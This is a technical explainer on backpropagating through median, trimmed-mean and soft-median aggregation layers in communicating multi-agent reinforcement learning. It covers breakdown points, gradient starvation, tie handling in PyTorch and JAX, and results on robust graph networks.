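# Training communicating agents end to end through median and trimmed-mean layers

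## Background: learned messages and rules that resist a few bad senders

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to do a task together by trial and error, and each usually sees only part of the situation. For example, a car nearing a junction cannot see what is coming round the corner, but another car may. Communication helps, and in many systems the agents learn what their messages mean during training instead of using a language someone designed. Each agent has a neural network, called the encoder, that turns its observation into a message, which is a vector of real numbers. An agent that hears from many others has to combine their messages into one vector of fixed size, using a function called the aggregation rule. The simplest rule is to average the messages.

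Agents are easy to train through an average, but one faulty or hijacked sender can move an average any distance. The main robust alternatives in statistics are the median and the trimmed mean, and replacing the average with one of them takes about one line of code. It is much less clear that a team can still learn to communicate this way, because the usual training method needs a gradient for every sender, and these rules pass little or no gradient to most senders.

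### How a receiver's loss reaches a sender

A team has $n$ senders and one receiver. Sender $i$ makes an observation $o_i$, and its encoder, with parameters $\theta_i$, produces the message $m_i = E_{\theta_i}(o_i)$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The senders may share one encoder or have one each. The receiver applies the aggregation rule $A$ to the messages to get a single vector $c = A(m_1, \dots, m_n)$, feeds $c$ and its own observation into a policy network, and acts. The whole team then gets one reward. In most real systems every agent both sends and receives. This changes little except that, for each receiver, $n$ is the number of other agents.

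How should a sender find out that its message was a poor one? Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared two answers. The first treats a message as one more action, which the sender picks and then reinforces if reward follows. The second, Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning or DIAL, wires the sender's output directly into the receiver's input during training. The message is then an ordinary activation inside one large network, and backpropagation, the chain-rule procedure that trains neural networks, carries the receiver's error back into the sender. With an aggregation rule in between, the gradient for sender $i$ is a product:

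$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} \cdot \frac{\partial c}{\partial m_i} \cdot \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here $L$ is the receiver's loss, which in DIAL is the squared error of its prediction of future reward. The first factor depends on the receiver's network, the middle one only on the aggregation rule, and the last on the sender's encoder. For an average, the middle factor is $1/n$ times the identity matrix, so every sender gets a signal in every coordinate at every step.

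A small example from Foerster and colleagues shows why backpropagating through messages works better than trial and error. Two agents each see a random bit, the first may send one bit to the second, and the reward is plus or minus one depending on both observations and the second agent's action. Before any protocol exists, every message earns zero on average, so a sender that learns from reward alone cannot tell which message is better. The backpropagated gradient depends on what the receiver saw and did, and its contributions do not cancel. On a harder task, where agents had to tell each other the identity of a handwritten digit one bit at a time, the trial-and-error method failed to learn, while DIAL, which uses the backpropagated gradient, reached optimal performance.

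DIAL rounded its messages to bits once training was over. The real-valued average comes from CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced the same year. For a team of $J$ agents with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_J$, agent $j$ receives

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

Dividing by $J-1$ keeps the scale of $c_j$ steady as the number of agents changes, and the order of the senders makes no difference. The median and trimmed mean share both properties, so either can replace the mean. In one test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, knowing only their own identity. CommNet agents trained on reward pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents that could not communicate.

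Both ideas are still in use. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) lists many successors to DIAL's end-to-end scheme. A later system by the same researchers, described in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), updates a shared message encoder with gradients from the receivers' networks. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) applies CommNet's formula unchanged to language models. Each model compresses its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers, and the receiver averages the messages from the others. Only the encoder and the receiver's input module are trained, with supervision instead of reward, while the language models stay fixed.

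Averaging is a respectable baseline for a robust rule to match, since it competes well with attention, a learned weighting of messages, on some tasks. In *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) compared the two in a game where each agent counts how many others share its label. They expected averaging to lose information as the number of labels grew, but going from 3 labels to 24 reduced the averaging team's performance by 0.7%, compared with 12.6% for the attention team. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) reports that attention did better throughout the hardest of three StarCraft combat scenarios, while averaging kept up in the other two if messages could travel over enough hops.

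Training of this kind has to be centralised, because the product above needs a derivative from the receiver's network, the senders' observations and the senders' parameters in one computation. This is easy to arrange in a simulator or a data centre. After deployment, each agent runs its own copy of the trained network, and the agents exchange messages but no gradients.

This division also means that senders can be attacked only at deployment, because whoever runs the training controls all of them during training. At deployment, an attacker controls up to $f$ of the $n$ senders and can make them send any vectors. The receiver does not know which senders the attacker controls.

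Two-agent tests by Gazzaev and colleagues suggest how much a wrong message can hurt accuracy. The experimenters split the supporting facts for science questions between the agents. The receiver answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with no message and 80.8% with the right one. Accuracy fell to 46.8% when the receiver got a message that the sender had produced for a different question, even though nobody had optimised that message to do harm.

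### Three rules and their breakdown points

The median and trimmed mean act on each coordinate of the messages separately, so it is enough to define them for one coordinate. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the senders' values there, and let $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ be the same values sorted. These sorted values are the order statistics. Then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

$$\text{median} = \begin{cases} x_{((n+1)/2)} & n \text{ odd} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_{(n/2)} + x_{(n/2+1)}\right) & n \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

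$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{1}{n-2k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(i)}, \qquad 0 \le k < n/2$$

The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest. Setting $k=0$ gives the mean, and the largest allowed $k$ gives the median. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual vector versions, with the trimming stated as a fraction of the senders. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* (Zuo, 2006) describes the mean as the most efficient estimator for normal data, the median as the most robust, and the trimmed mean as a compromise that John Tukey brought into data analysis in 1948. Small teams may have no setting between the mean and the median. With four senders, $k=1$ leaves two values, and their average is the median.

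Papers define the median differently for even $n$, which is easy to miss when comparing code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, average the two middle values, as above. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) takes the lower of the two. The two conventions give similar estimates but differ slightly for training, because two senders determine the output when the middle values are averaged and only one does when the lower is taken.

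The coordinate-wise median can be a message that nobody sent. For example, if three senders send $(1,5)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$, the median is $(2,2)$. A receiver trained on medians has to interpret such messages, which combine coordinates from different senders.

The standard measure of robustness is the breakdown point, which *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) defines as the smallest share of the $n$ inputs that must be replaced to move the output arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, because replacing one input is enough. A trimmed mean that drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values can tolerate up to $k$ bad values at each end, so its breakdown point is $(k+1)/n$. The median's breakdown point is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, where the brackets mean rounding down. This is half the senders when $n$ is even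 and a bare majority when $n$ is odd. *Robustness of the deepest projection regression functional* (Zuo, 2018) gives all three values.

Suppose five senders report 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and an attacker changes first the 0.2 and then also the 0.3 to 100.

| Rule | All honest | One changed | Two changed | Breakdown point, $n=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 20.46 | 40.40 | 1/5 |
| Trimmed mean, $k=1$ | 0.47 | 0.67 | 33.83 | 2/5 |
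| Median | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3/5 |

Chen and colleagues count differently, adding bad inputs to the honest ones instead of replacing any, which gives $1/(n+1)$ for the mean and exactly $1/2$ for the median. Replacement is the better count for a team of fixed size in which some members turn bad.

In that small experiment, two bad senders did not break the median, but they moved it from 0.5 to 0.9, the top of the honest range. Below the breakdown point, the median guarantees only that each coordinate of the output stays between the smallest and largest honest values. An attacker can still choose, within limits, where in that interval the output lands. This guarantee is excellent protection when honest senders nearly agree, but it may offer little protection when they are far apart, and using a median does not by itself make them agree.

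The breakdown point also measures only resistance to unlimited error, and messages are often bounded. DIAL, for example, passes every message through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1. No rule can break down on such messages, and one bad sender can shift the mean by at most $1/n$. The breakdown point is therefore more reliable for ranking the three rules than for judging the mean helpless or the median safe. Finite errors can still do a lot of damage. Chen and colleagues studied graph networks, which classify each node of a network by a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. Adding one well-chosen link was enough to change the predicted class of about 80% of the nodes in one citation network and 85% in another. This evidence comes from a neighbouring field, but in both cases a network acts on an average of learned vectors.

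### The same rules in distributed learning

Most of the literature on "Byzantine-robust aggregation" addresses a different problem from training through a median or trimmed mean. (In distributed computing, a Byzantine machine is one that may behave arbitrarily.) In the algorithm of Yin and colleagues, a central server sends the current model to many worker machines. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back. The server then updates the model once, using the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of these gradients. Every worker has finished backpropagation before the server takes the median, so the update doesn't require the median's derivative. In a communicating team, the loss is computed after the median, so training has to backpropagate through the median.

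*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compares eight aggregation rules, including the median and trimmed mean, on model updates from groups of four to six hospitals. Robust aggregation of this kind is even easier to confuse with learned communication within multi-agent reinforcement learning, where even the titles are similar. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) considers agents that exchange messages over a network, and several of the earlier methods it reviews use trimmed means. But those messages contain the parameters of the agents' value and reward estimates, which the agents combine while learning, rather than observations that an encoder has converted into a form a teammate can act on.

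The definitions and breakdown points carry over from that work, but most of the rest does not. There, the attack comes during training instead of after it. More importantly, the error bounds of Yin and colleagues assume that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, so that their gradients are noisy estimates of one quantity and the middle value is a reasonable estimate of it. Teammates, however, communicate because they see different things. The assumption is doubtful even among hospitals. Malkani found that the unweighted robust rules discounted whichever hospital's updates were the most atypical, and in two of the three datasets this affected larger institutions. A scout who is the only one to have seen an obstacle is atypical in the same way, which suggests a limit on what information can pass through a median.

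However, an encoder can adapt to the rule, whereas a hospital's update is determined by its patients' records. If training works, the senders might learn to encode information in a form that survives the rule. Can the encoders be trained when the rule gives most senders no gradient in most coordinates? If so, what do they learn to send? And what does the team lose by using the rule when nobody attacks?

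## Backpropagating through an exact median or trimmed mean

Replacing the mean with a median or trimmed mean changes only $\partial c / \partial m_i$, the middle factor in a sender's gradient. These rules act on each coordinate separately, so this factor is a diagonal matrix. Each diagonal entry is the derivative of the output in one coordinate with respect to the sender's value in that coordinate.

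### One coordinate, five senders

Suppose the $n$ values in a coordinate all differ. A small enough change to any one of them leaves their order as it was, so the value of rank $r$ still comes from the same sender. It moves one for one with that sender's value and does not respond to anyone else's:

$$\frac{\partial x_{(r)}}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if sender } i \text{ has rank } r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

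All three rules are weighted sums of order statistics, so a sender's derivative is just the weight that the rule gives to the sender's rank. For the mean this is $1/n$ at every rank. For the median of an odd number of values it is 1 at the middle rank and 0 elsewhere. For the trimmed mean it is $1/(n-2k)$ at the ranks that survive the trimming and 0 at the others. Here are the derivatives when five senders send 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0:

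| Sender's value | Mean | Trimmed mean, $k=1$ | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Output** | **0.94** | **0.533** | **0.5** |

Each column of derivatives sums to 1 whatever the values are, because raising every sender's value by the same small amount raises the output by that amount. The median therefore passes back the same total gradient as the mean, but it gives all of it to one sender instead of spreading it over five.

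When messages have several coordinates, the gradient for each coordinate can go to a different sender. In the earlier example, the messages $(1,5)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$ have the median $(2,2)$, so the second sender gets the gradient for the first coordinate, the third sender gets the gradient for the second coordinate, and the first sender gets no gradient.

If four of the five values stay fixed and only the one now at 0.5 varies, the median is 0.4 when that value is below 0.4, 0.7 when it is above 0.7, and the value itself in between. The median is therefore the sender's value clipped to the window between the two middle values of the other four senders, and the sender has a gradient only inside that window. The window for the sender at 3.0 runs from 0.4 to 0.5, so that sender is far outside it and has no gradient. The trimmed mean with $k=1$ has a wider window, from the smallest to the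 largest of the other values, and a slope of 1/3 inside it instead of 1.

### A shared encoder mostly sees noise

The sender in the middle changes from one situation to the next. Suppose the senders are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them would not change the statistics of their values. Then each has the middle value with probability $1/n$. Its derivative averages $1/n$, exactly as under the mean, but with a variance of

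$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

where the mean has none. For five senders the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, twice as large. In general the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n-1}$ times the average, so the relative noise grows with the team. The corresponding variance for the trimmed mean is

$$\frac{2k}{n^2(n-2k)}$$

which is zero at $k=0$ and equals the median's variance at the largest $k$ when $n$ is odd. Dropping one value at each end of five gives 0.027, a sixth of the median's 0.16. This is a good reason to trim no more than the expected number of attackers requires.

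Training averages away much of this noise. In a 64-coordinate message from one of five senders, about 13 coordinates receive gradient at each step. If the coordinates were independent, the number would usually be between 10 and 16. Over a batch of 100 independent examples, the average derivative in any one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.04 around its mean of 0.2. But real coordinates are not independent. A sender with an unusual observation may well be extreme in most coordinates at once, and then it gets almost no gradient for that observation.

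How much this matters depends on whether the senders share an encoder. If they do, write $s(j)$ for the sender with the middle value in coordinate $j$. The gradient for the shared parameters is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j} \cdot \frac{\partial m_{s(j),j}}{\partial \theta}$$

The mean would replace the last factor with the average over all senders. Under the median, a shared encoder still gets a signal for every coordinate at every step, but each signal comes from one observation instead of five, much like training on a smaller sample.

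However, the median biases the sample toward observations that produce middling values, so the encoder gets plenty of correction on those and little on observations that produce extreme values. The gradient is still correct, because a small change to an extreme value would not change the output. Training does still change the encoder's response to a rare observation, because the same weights handle every observation, but as a side effect of updates made for other observations.

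### A separate encoder can stop learning

If each sender has its own encoder, the other senders' gradients can't make up for a missing one. Suppose the fifth sender's encoder starts out producing values around 3 in some coordinate, while the other four produce values between 0 and 1. The mean would give the fifth encoder a derivative of 0.2 at every step. The median always gives it zero, whatever the observation, so nothing in the loss pulls its values back towards the others. The trimmed mean also gives it zero, because its value is always the largest. If the ranks in a coordinate never change, a trimmed mean leaves $2k$ senders without a gradient there, and the median of an odd number of values leaves all but one without a gradient.

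Rectified linear units (ReLUs) have a similar problem. They output zero for every negative input, so a unit whose input is always negative has no gradient and may never recover. In *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) cite these "dying" units as a case where a smooth replacement helped, and list the median and sorting among other operations whose zero gradients hinder training. Their libraries provide smooth versions of both.

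A sender is unlikely to receive no gradient in every coordinate just because its encoder started with unlucky offsets. With five senders, random offsets give it the middle value in about a fifth of the coordinates, and 13 out of 64 is enough to learn something. A difference in scale is more dangerous. Suppose four senders' values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the fifth's have the same centre but standard deviation 10. The fifth sender then has the middle value only about 2.4% of the time, or in one or two coordinates out of 64. This could easily happen in a mixed team, for example if one agent has a different kind of sensor and nobody has put the encoders' outputs on a common scale.

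A starved coordinate can start receiving gradient again. The other senders' values may drift towards it, or it may move when the encoder is updated through coordinates that still receive gradient, since all the coordinates usually share hidden layers. Either way, the recovery is a side effect of other updates. The derivation shows that starvation is possible and what makes it likely, but only experiments could show how often it occurs in trained teams.

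### The gradient jumps when senders cross

When two senders' values cross at the middle rank, the median's output stays continuous because the two values are equal at that moment, but its gradient jumps from one sender to the other. Standard convergence proofs for gradient descent assume a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and the median violates this assumption at every such crossing.

In practice, steps overshoot. In the five-value example, suppose the loss would be lowest if the output were 0.9. The gradient step raises the third sender's value, now 0.5. A step of 0.4 takes that value to 0.9, but the output reaches only 0.7 because the fourth sender is now in the middle and gets the gradient on the next step. The slope was correct only inside the third sender's window. These windows narrow as a team grows because the gaps between values near the middle shrink, so a step size that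 works for five senders may be too large for fifty.

A shared encoder also reduces this problem. An update that raises one sender's value will often raise the others' too, and if they all move together, the output moves as the gradient predicts. Crossings between senders with nearly the same observation are also harmless, because their gradients for the shared parameters are nearly the same. Crossings can cause problems when senders send the same value for different reasons. Their gradients may point in opposite directions, and a tiny change in the situation then determines which one updates the encoder.

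### What happens at an exact tie

At a crossing the derivative does not exist, but automatic differentiation, the software that carries out backpropagation, still returns a number. Lee, Yu and colleagues ask whether automatic differentiation is correct in any formal sense for functions with such kinks. For rules based on sorting, a short argument gives much of the answer.

For any fixed ordering of the $n$ values, the rule is linear, so the software's derivative is exact except possibly at ties. Two encoders that send different functions of the parameters usually tie only at isolated parameter settings, which have zero volume. If they tie throughout a region of parameter settings, their values are the same function there and have the same derivative, so it doesn't matter how the software divides the gradient between them, provided the shares sum to 1. For encoders built from the usual smooth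 or piecewise linear parts, the computed gradient is therefore correct at almost every parameter setting.

This covers the most common kind of tie, in which teammates share an encoder, have identical observations and therefore send identical messages. The shared parameters get the right gradient whichever message the software selects.

At the remaining isolated points, the software can return the wrong derivative. Suppose three senders share a single parameter $\theta$ and send $\theta$, $-\theta$ and 0. The median is 0 for every $\theta$, so its derivative is 0. But at $\theta = 0$ all three values tie, and software that selects one sender returns 1, $-1$ or 0 depending on which it picks. Splitting the gradient evenly among the senders gives the right answer here. But if the third sender sends $2\theta$ instead, the median is always $\theta$ and its derivative is 1, whereas an even split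 gives 2/3. These isolated points matter because some training runs start at one. For example, initialising the encoder's last layer to zero makes all the messages tie at the first step, even though the observations behind them differ.

Computer arithmetic also makes ties more common than the argument suggests. The 16-bit format bfloat16, popular for training, has only 128 distinct values from 0.5 up to 1. Five values drawn uniformly at random from that range include at least one tie about 8% of the time. These ties do little harm, because choosing either tied sender gives a gradient that is correct at a very nearby point.

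Ties at zero are worse. Suppose the encoder ends in a ReLU, and each of five senders independently sends exactly 0 in a given coordinate half the time. The median is 0 whenever at least three senders send 0, which happens half the time. All the gradient then goes to a sender whose ReLU is inactive and blocks it, so no encoder gets a gradient from that coordinate at that step. With the mean, this happens only when all five send 0, about 3% of the time. The computed derivative is correct, since the output really is flat there, but a ReLU at the end of an encoder works poorly with a median.

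### What PyTorch and JAX do

PyTorch and JAX, two widely used libraries for training networks, handle ties and even numbers of senders differently, and the two forms of PyTorch's *torch.median* are also inconsistent with each other. According to its documentation, one form takes the median of a whole array and the other takes medians along one dimension. A team needs the second form because training handles many situations and coordinates at once and takes the median only across senders.

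| Function | Even number of values | Gradient at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch median, whole array | lower of the middle two | split evenly among the tied values |
| PyTorch median, along a dimension | lower of the middle two | all to one value, which may differ between CPU and GPU |
| JAX median | average of the middle two | follows the sorted order |

The even split came from a change to PyTorch titled *Evenly distribute output grad into all matching inputs for min/max/median*. Its test uses an array of three ones and three zeros and checks that three entries get a gradient of 1/3 each. When the median is taken along a dimension, however, the function records the position of one median value per row and sends the whole gradient there. Sorting also sends gradients to recorded positions, according to a copy of PyTorch's derivative rules on Gemfury, so a trimmed mean built from a sort also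 has to break ties. If two senders tie at the trimming boundary, one gets its full share of the gradient and the other gets none.

According to a comment in those rules, the version along a dimension is "in theory incorrect" when the middle falls inside a run of equal values. With the values 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, moving any single 0.5 slightly leaves the median at 0.5, so each sender's derivative is zero. For a team with a shared encoder, though, the "incorrect" gradient is more useful. If the three tied senders have the same observation, an update moves all three values together, and the median moves with them. A total gradient of 1 is correct here, and a gradient of zero would stop the encoder from learning in that coordinate.

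PyTorch's general policy for kinks would sometimes give the median a different gradient. Where a function is locally convex, like a maximum, the policy calls for the subgradient with the smallest norm, and there is a matching rule for locally concave functions. A reply in the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions* explains that, when two values tie for the maximum, each therefore gets half the gradient, which guarantees a direction of descent. When exactly two values in an odd-sized set tie at the median, the median behaves locally like the maximum or the minimum of those two, so the same policy would also split the gradient equally between them. PyTorch's median along a dimension instead gives the whole gradient to one of them, although its maximum function *torch.amax* does split the gradient evenly between tied values along a dimension.

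For JAX, the last entry in the table is partly an inference. JAX's source code computes a median by sorting the values and averaging the two middle entries, which are the same entry if the number of values is odd. By default, JAX's sorting function leaves tied values in their original order. If the sort inside the median does the same, the senders' order in the array always decides a tie. If separate encoders often produce tied values, the same sender would then get the gradient every time. Shuffling the order would prevent this.

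An even number of senders needs more care than ties do, because it affects every step. JAX's documentation gives the median of 2, 4, 7 and 1 as 3, with a derivative of one half for each of the senders at 2 and 4. PyTorch's *torch.median* returns 2 and gives the whole gradient to that sender, but users can average the middle two by calling PyTorch's quantile function instead. With four exchangeable senders, averaging reduces the variance of a sender's derivative from 0.19 to 0.06, so it helps a small team a good deal.

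Writing the backward pass by hand is riskier than using either library. In the forum thread *Backward function of median*, one reply shows PyTorch's gradient for three rows of four numbers, with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Another participant then posts a replacement that passes the full gradient to every entry equal to the median. If three entries tie at the median, the total gradient triples. With four different numbers, the median lies between two of them, so no entry equals it and the gradient is zero.

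### Graph networks have trained through exact medians

Work on graph networks provides evidence that such gradients are good enough to train on. *Invariance-Preserving Localized Activation Functions for Graph Neural Networks* (Ruiz, Gama and colleagues, 2019) derives the backward pass for a network that takes medians over each node's neighbours. The median's derivative is a matrix $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is 1 if node $j$ supplied the median at node $i$ and 0 otherwise. This is the same result as above, with nodes in place of agents. Sorting adds computation to the forward pass, but the backward pass only has to look up which node supplied each value.

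The first layer of their network computes a weighted sum of nearby values at every node, using the same learned weights everywhere, much like a team with a shared encoder. The next step would normally be a ReLU at each node. They replaced it with a learned combination of the node's own value $u_i$ and one or more medians:

$$z_i = w_0 u_i + w_1\, \mathrm{median}\{u_j : j \text{ within one hop of } i\} + \dots$$

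*Median Activation Functions for Graph Neural Networks* (Ruiz, Gama and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design. In one experiment, a graph network was trained to identify which of the ten best-connected accounts in a network of 237 Twitter accounts had started a simulated rumour. Over ten rounds, accuracy averaged 62.1% with ReLU and 97.6% with one-hop medians, which added only two parameters to that part of the network (162 instead of 160). Adding two-hop medians raised accuracy to 99.2%.

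The gap shows the value of adding a nonlinear step across neighbours. The experiment did not compare the median with the mean, because both versions already combine neighbours by weighted sums in the first layer, and the median replaced a ReLU, which acts on one node at a time. A maximum over neighbours is also a nonlinear step, and in the 2019 tests on random graphs the one-hop median and the one-hop maximum both beat ReLU by at least 6.5 percentage points.

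The Twitter result is also the largest of its kind. On a Facebook network with five possible sources, one-hop medians raised accuracy from 70.3% to 79.3%. The typical error in predicting 20 users' film ratings fell only from 0.987 to 0.962 on a five-point scale. Two-hop medians did worse than ReLU at recognising Jane Austen's prose.

Ordinary backpropagation worked in all of these cases, with the exact median and no smoothing. The maximum also passes its gradient to a single node, so its results support the same conclusion.

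But the design avoids most of the difficulties described above. All nodes share their weights, so a node that receives no gradient of its own still learns from the others' gradients. The term $w_0 u_i$ also lets gradient reach every node without passing through the median. The nodes have different neighbours, which spreads the gradient among them. Each row of $P$ contains a single 1, so on average each node supplies one median. In a team of six agents where everyone hears everyone else, all six medians in a coordinate come from the same two agents, the third and fourth in sorted order. The network also learned from labelled examples, which give a much cleaner signal than a team's reward. The results are good evidence that a shared encoder can learn through an exact median, but they don't show whether separate encoders can.

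## Smooth substitutes whose gradients reach more senders

A smooth relaxation of the median responds to several senders instead of one. Paulus and colleagues, whose SoftJAX and SoftTorch libraries collect most of the known methods, require such a function to be differentiable almost everywhere, to have no long flat stretches, and to approach the hard median as the temperature goes to zero.

A robust rule can meet the second condition only in part. If its output stays bounded as one sender's value goes to infinity, that sender's gradient must average to zero over that range. A relaxation can therefore widen the range of values over which senders get a gradient, with the temperature setting the width, but any rule that resists outliers will give almost no gradient to a sender whose value is far enough out.

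### Weighting senders by their distance from the median

The simplest substitute keeps the average but gives less weight to values far from the median. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, introduced it as the Soft Median. In one coordinate, with hard median $\mu$ and temperature $T$, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-|x_i-\mu|/T}}{\sum_j e^{-|x_j-\mu|/T}}$$

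The five values from the previous section, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 3.0, are at distances 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 2.5 from their median. At temperature 0.2 the weights are 0.064, 0.287, 0.474, 0.174 and about two millionths, and the output is 0.48. At temperature 2 the sender at 3.0 has a weight of 0.07, which pulls the output up to 0.62. At temperature 100 the weights are nearly equal and the output is 0.93, close to the mean of 0.94. As the temperature goes to infinity, every weight approaches $1/n$ and the output approaches the mean.

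Moving a sender's value changes both the value and its weight. For any sender other than the middle one, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = w_i\left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{sign}(x_i-\mu)\,(x_i-y)}{T}\right)$$

The middle sender's value is also the centre from which the rule measures all the distances, so moving it changes everyone's weight. Its derivative is its own weight plus the sum of the terms that the formula subtracts for the others:

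$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \mu} = w_{\text{mid}} + \sum_{i \ne \text{mid}} w_i\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(x_i-\mu)\,(x_i-y)}{T}$$

| Sender's value | Hard median | Soft Median, $T=0.2$ | Soft Median, $T=2$ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.058 | 0.153 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.172 | 0.214 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.903 | 0.428 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.017 | 0.219 | 0.2 |
| 3.0 | 0 | −0.00002 | −0.014 | 0.2 |
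| **Output** | **0.5** | **0.48** | **0.62** | **0.94** |

At temperature 0.2, the middle sender has less than half the weight but 90% of the net gradient, and nearly half of that gradient comes through the centre. So the Soft Median spreads the gradient across senders much less than it spreads the weight. Code that treats the centre as a constant would spread the gradient more evenly, but the derivatives would then add up to 0.57 instead of 1.

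The negative entries are correct. A sender's derivative turns negative once it is more than $T$ from the output, because the weight it loses by moving further out then affects the output more than the change in its value does. The separate encoder stuck at 3.0 does get a gradient at temperature 2, but if lowering the output would reduce the loss, the update raises the encoder's value, moving it further from the other senders.

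SoftJAX has an option to avoid negative gradients by using the weights themselves as the backward derivatives. At temperature 0.2, the sender at 0.1 would get a derivative of 0.064 instead of −0.058. The weights are not the actual derivatives of the output, but they are never negative and add up to 1.

For messages with $d$ coordinates, the published Soft Median gives each sender a single weight, based on the distance between its whole message and the coordinate-wise median, divided by $T\sqrt{d}$. At low temperature $T$, it returns the actual message nearest to that median instead of a mixture of coordinates from different senders. However, an attacker can exploit the single weight by putting all its error in one coordinate. With 64 coordinates, this lowers the exponent in the attacker's weight by only an eighth as much as it would if the rule treated that coordinate separately. To approximate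 the coordinate-wise median itself, a receiver should apply the one-dimensional formula in each coordinate.

The Soft Median is a cheaper version of the Soft Medoid, which Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, introduced a year earlier. It needs no median. Each sender's weight depends on its total distance to all the others:

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\right)$$

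At low temperature this selects the medoid, the message with the smallest total distance to the rest. The total grows with the number of senders, so a temperature chosen for five senders makes the selection sharper with ten, unless the sum is divided by $n$.

### How these averages performed in graph networks

The experiments come from a neighbouring field with a similar set-up. A graph network trains on clean data, and at test time an attacker adds links to the graph, each acting like an extra hostile sender. In the 2020 paper, Geisler and colleagues compared aggregation rules on Cora ML, a citation dataset in which the graph network classifies papers by subject. All the versions below use graph diffusion, a preprocessing step that gives each node more neighbours. The robustness score is the share of nodes whose prediction is correct and certified not to change, summed over different numbers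 of added and deleted links.

| Aggregation rule | Clean accuracy | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 83.5% | 1.98 |
| Hard coordinate-wise median | 80.1% | 2.38 |
| Hard medoid | 72.4% | 4.05 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=1$ | 82.3% | 4.31 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.5$ | 79.5% | 5.07 |
| Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$ | 77.0% | 5.60 |

Replacing the hard medoid with the Soft Medoid at temperature 1 recovered almost ten points of clean accuracy and raised robustness slightly. The gains could come from better gradients, or from the soft rule averaging over more neighbours at test time, which would help even if training were equally easy. Training with the soft gradient and testing with the hard rule could separate the two explanations, but the table does not include this experiment.

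Lowering the temperature to about 0.2 increased robustness but reduced accuracy. Below that, the robustness score fell too. Geisler and colleagues suggest that the rule then uses only one input, whereas at a suitable temperature it averages the clean neighbours and excludes the hostile ones.

The Soft Median did about as well in 2021. With diffusion, its clean accuracy on Cora ML was 82.4%, against 84.2% for the weighted sum. An attack designed against an ordinary graph network changed 10% of the links and reduced these accuracies to 75.2% and 67.4%. When Geisler and colleagues designed the same attack against each model directly, the accuracies were 69.0% and 64.5%, so the Soft Median's lead shrank from 7.8 points to 4.5. A smooth rule helps attackers as well as encoders, because both use its gradient. The best temperature was usually 0.2 or 0.5 on small graphs and higher on larger ones.

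### Softening the sort

Another approach computes the median with a soft sort. Sorting multiplies the list of values by a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row. A soft sort replaces each row with non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the middle row gives the median as a weighted average of the values.

SoftSort sorts the values exactly and then sets row $r$ to a softmax of the negative distances from the $r$-th sorted value. NeuralSort uses a different score for value $x_j$ in row $r$:

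$$(2r-n-1)\,x_j - \sum_{l=1}^{n} |x_j-x_l|$$

In the middle row of an odd-sized list, the first term disappears, leaving only the total distance. So in one coordinate, SoftSort's median is exactly the Soft Median, and NeuralSort's is exactly the Soft Medoid. The published graph experiments therefore also give some evidence about the softened sorts, although they used whole messages instead of single coordinates.

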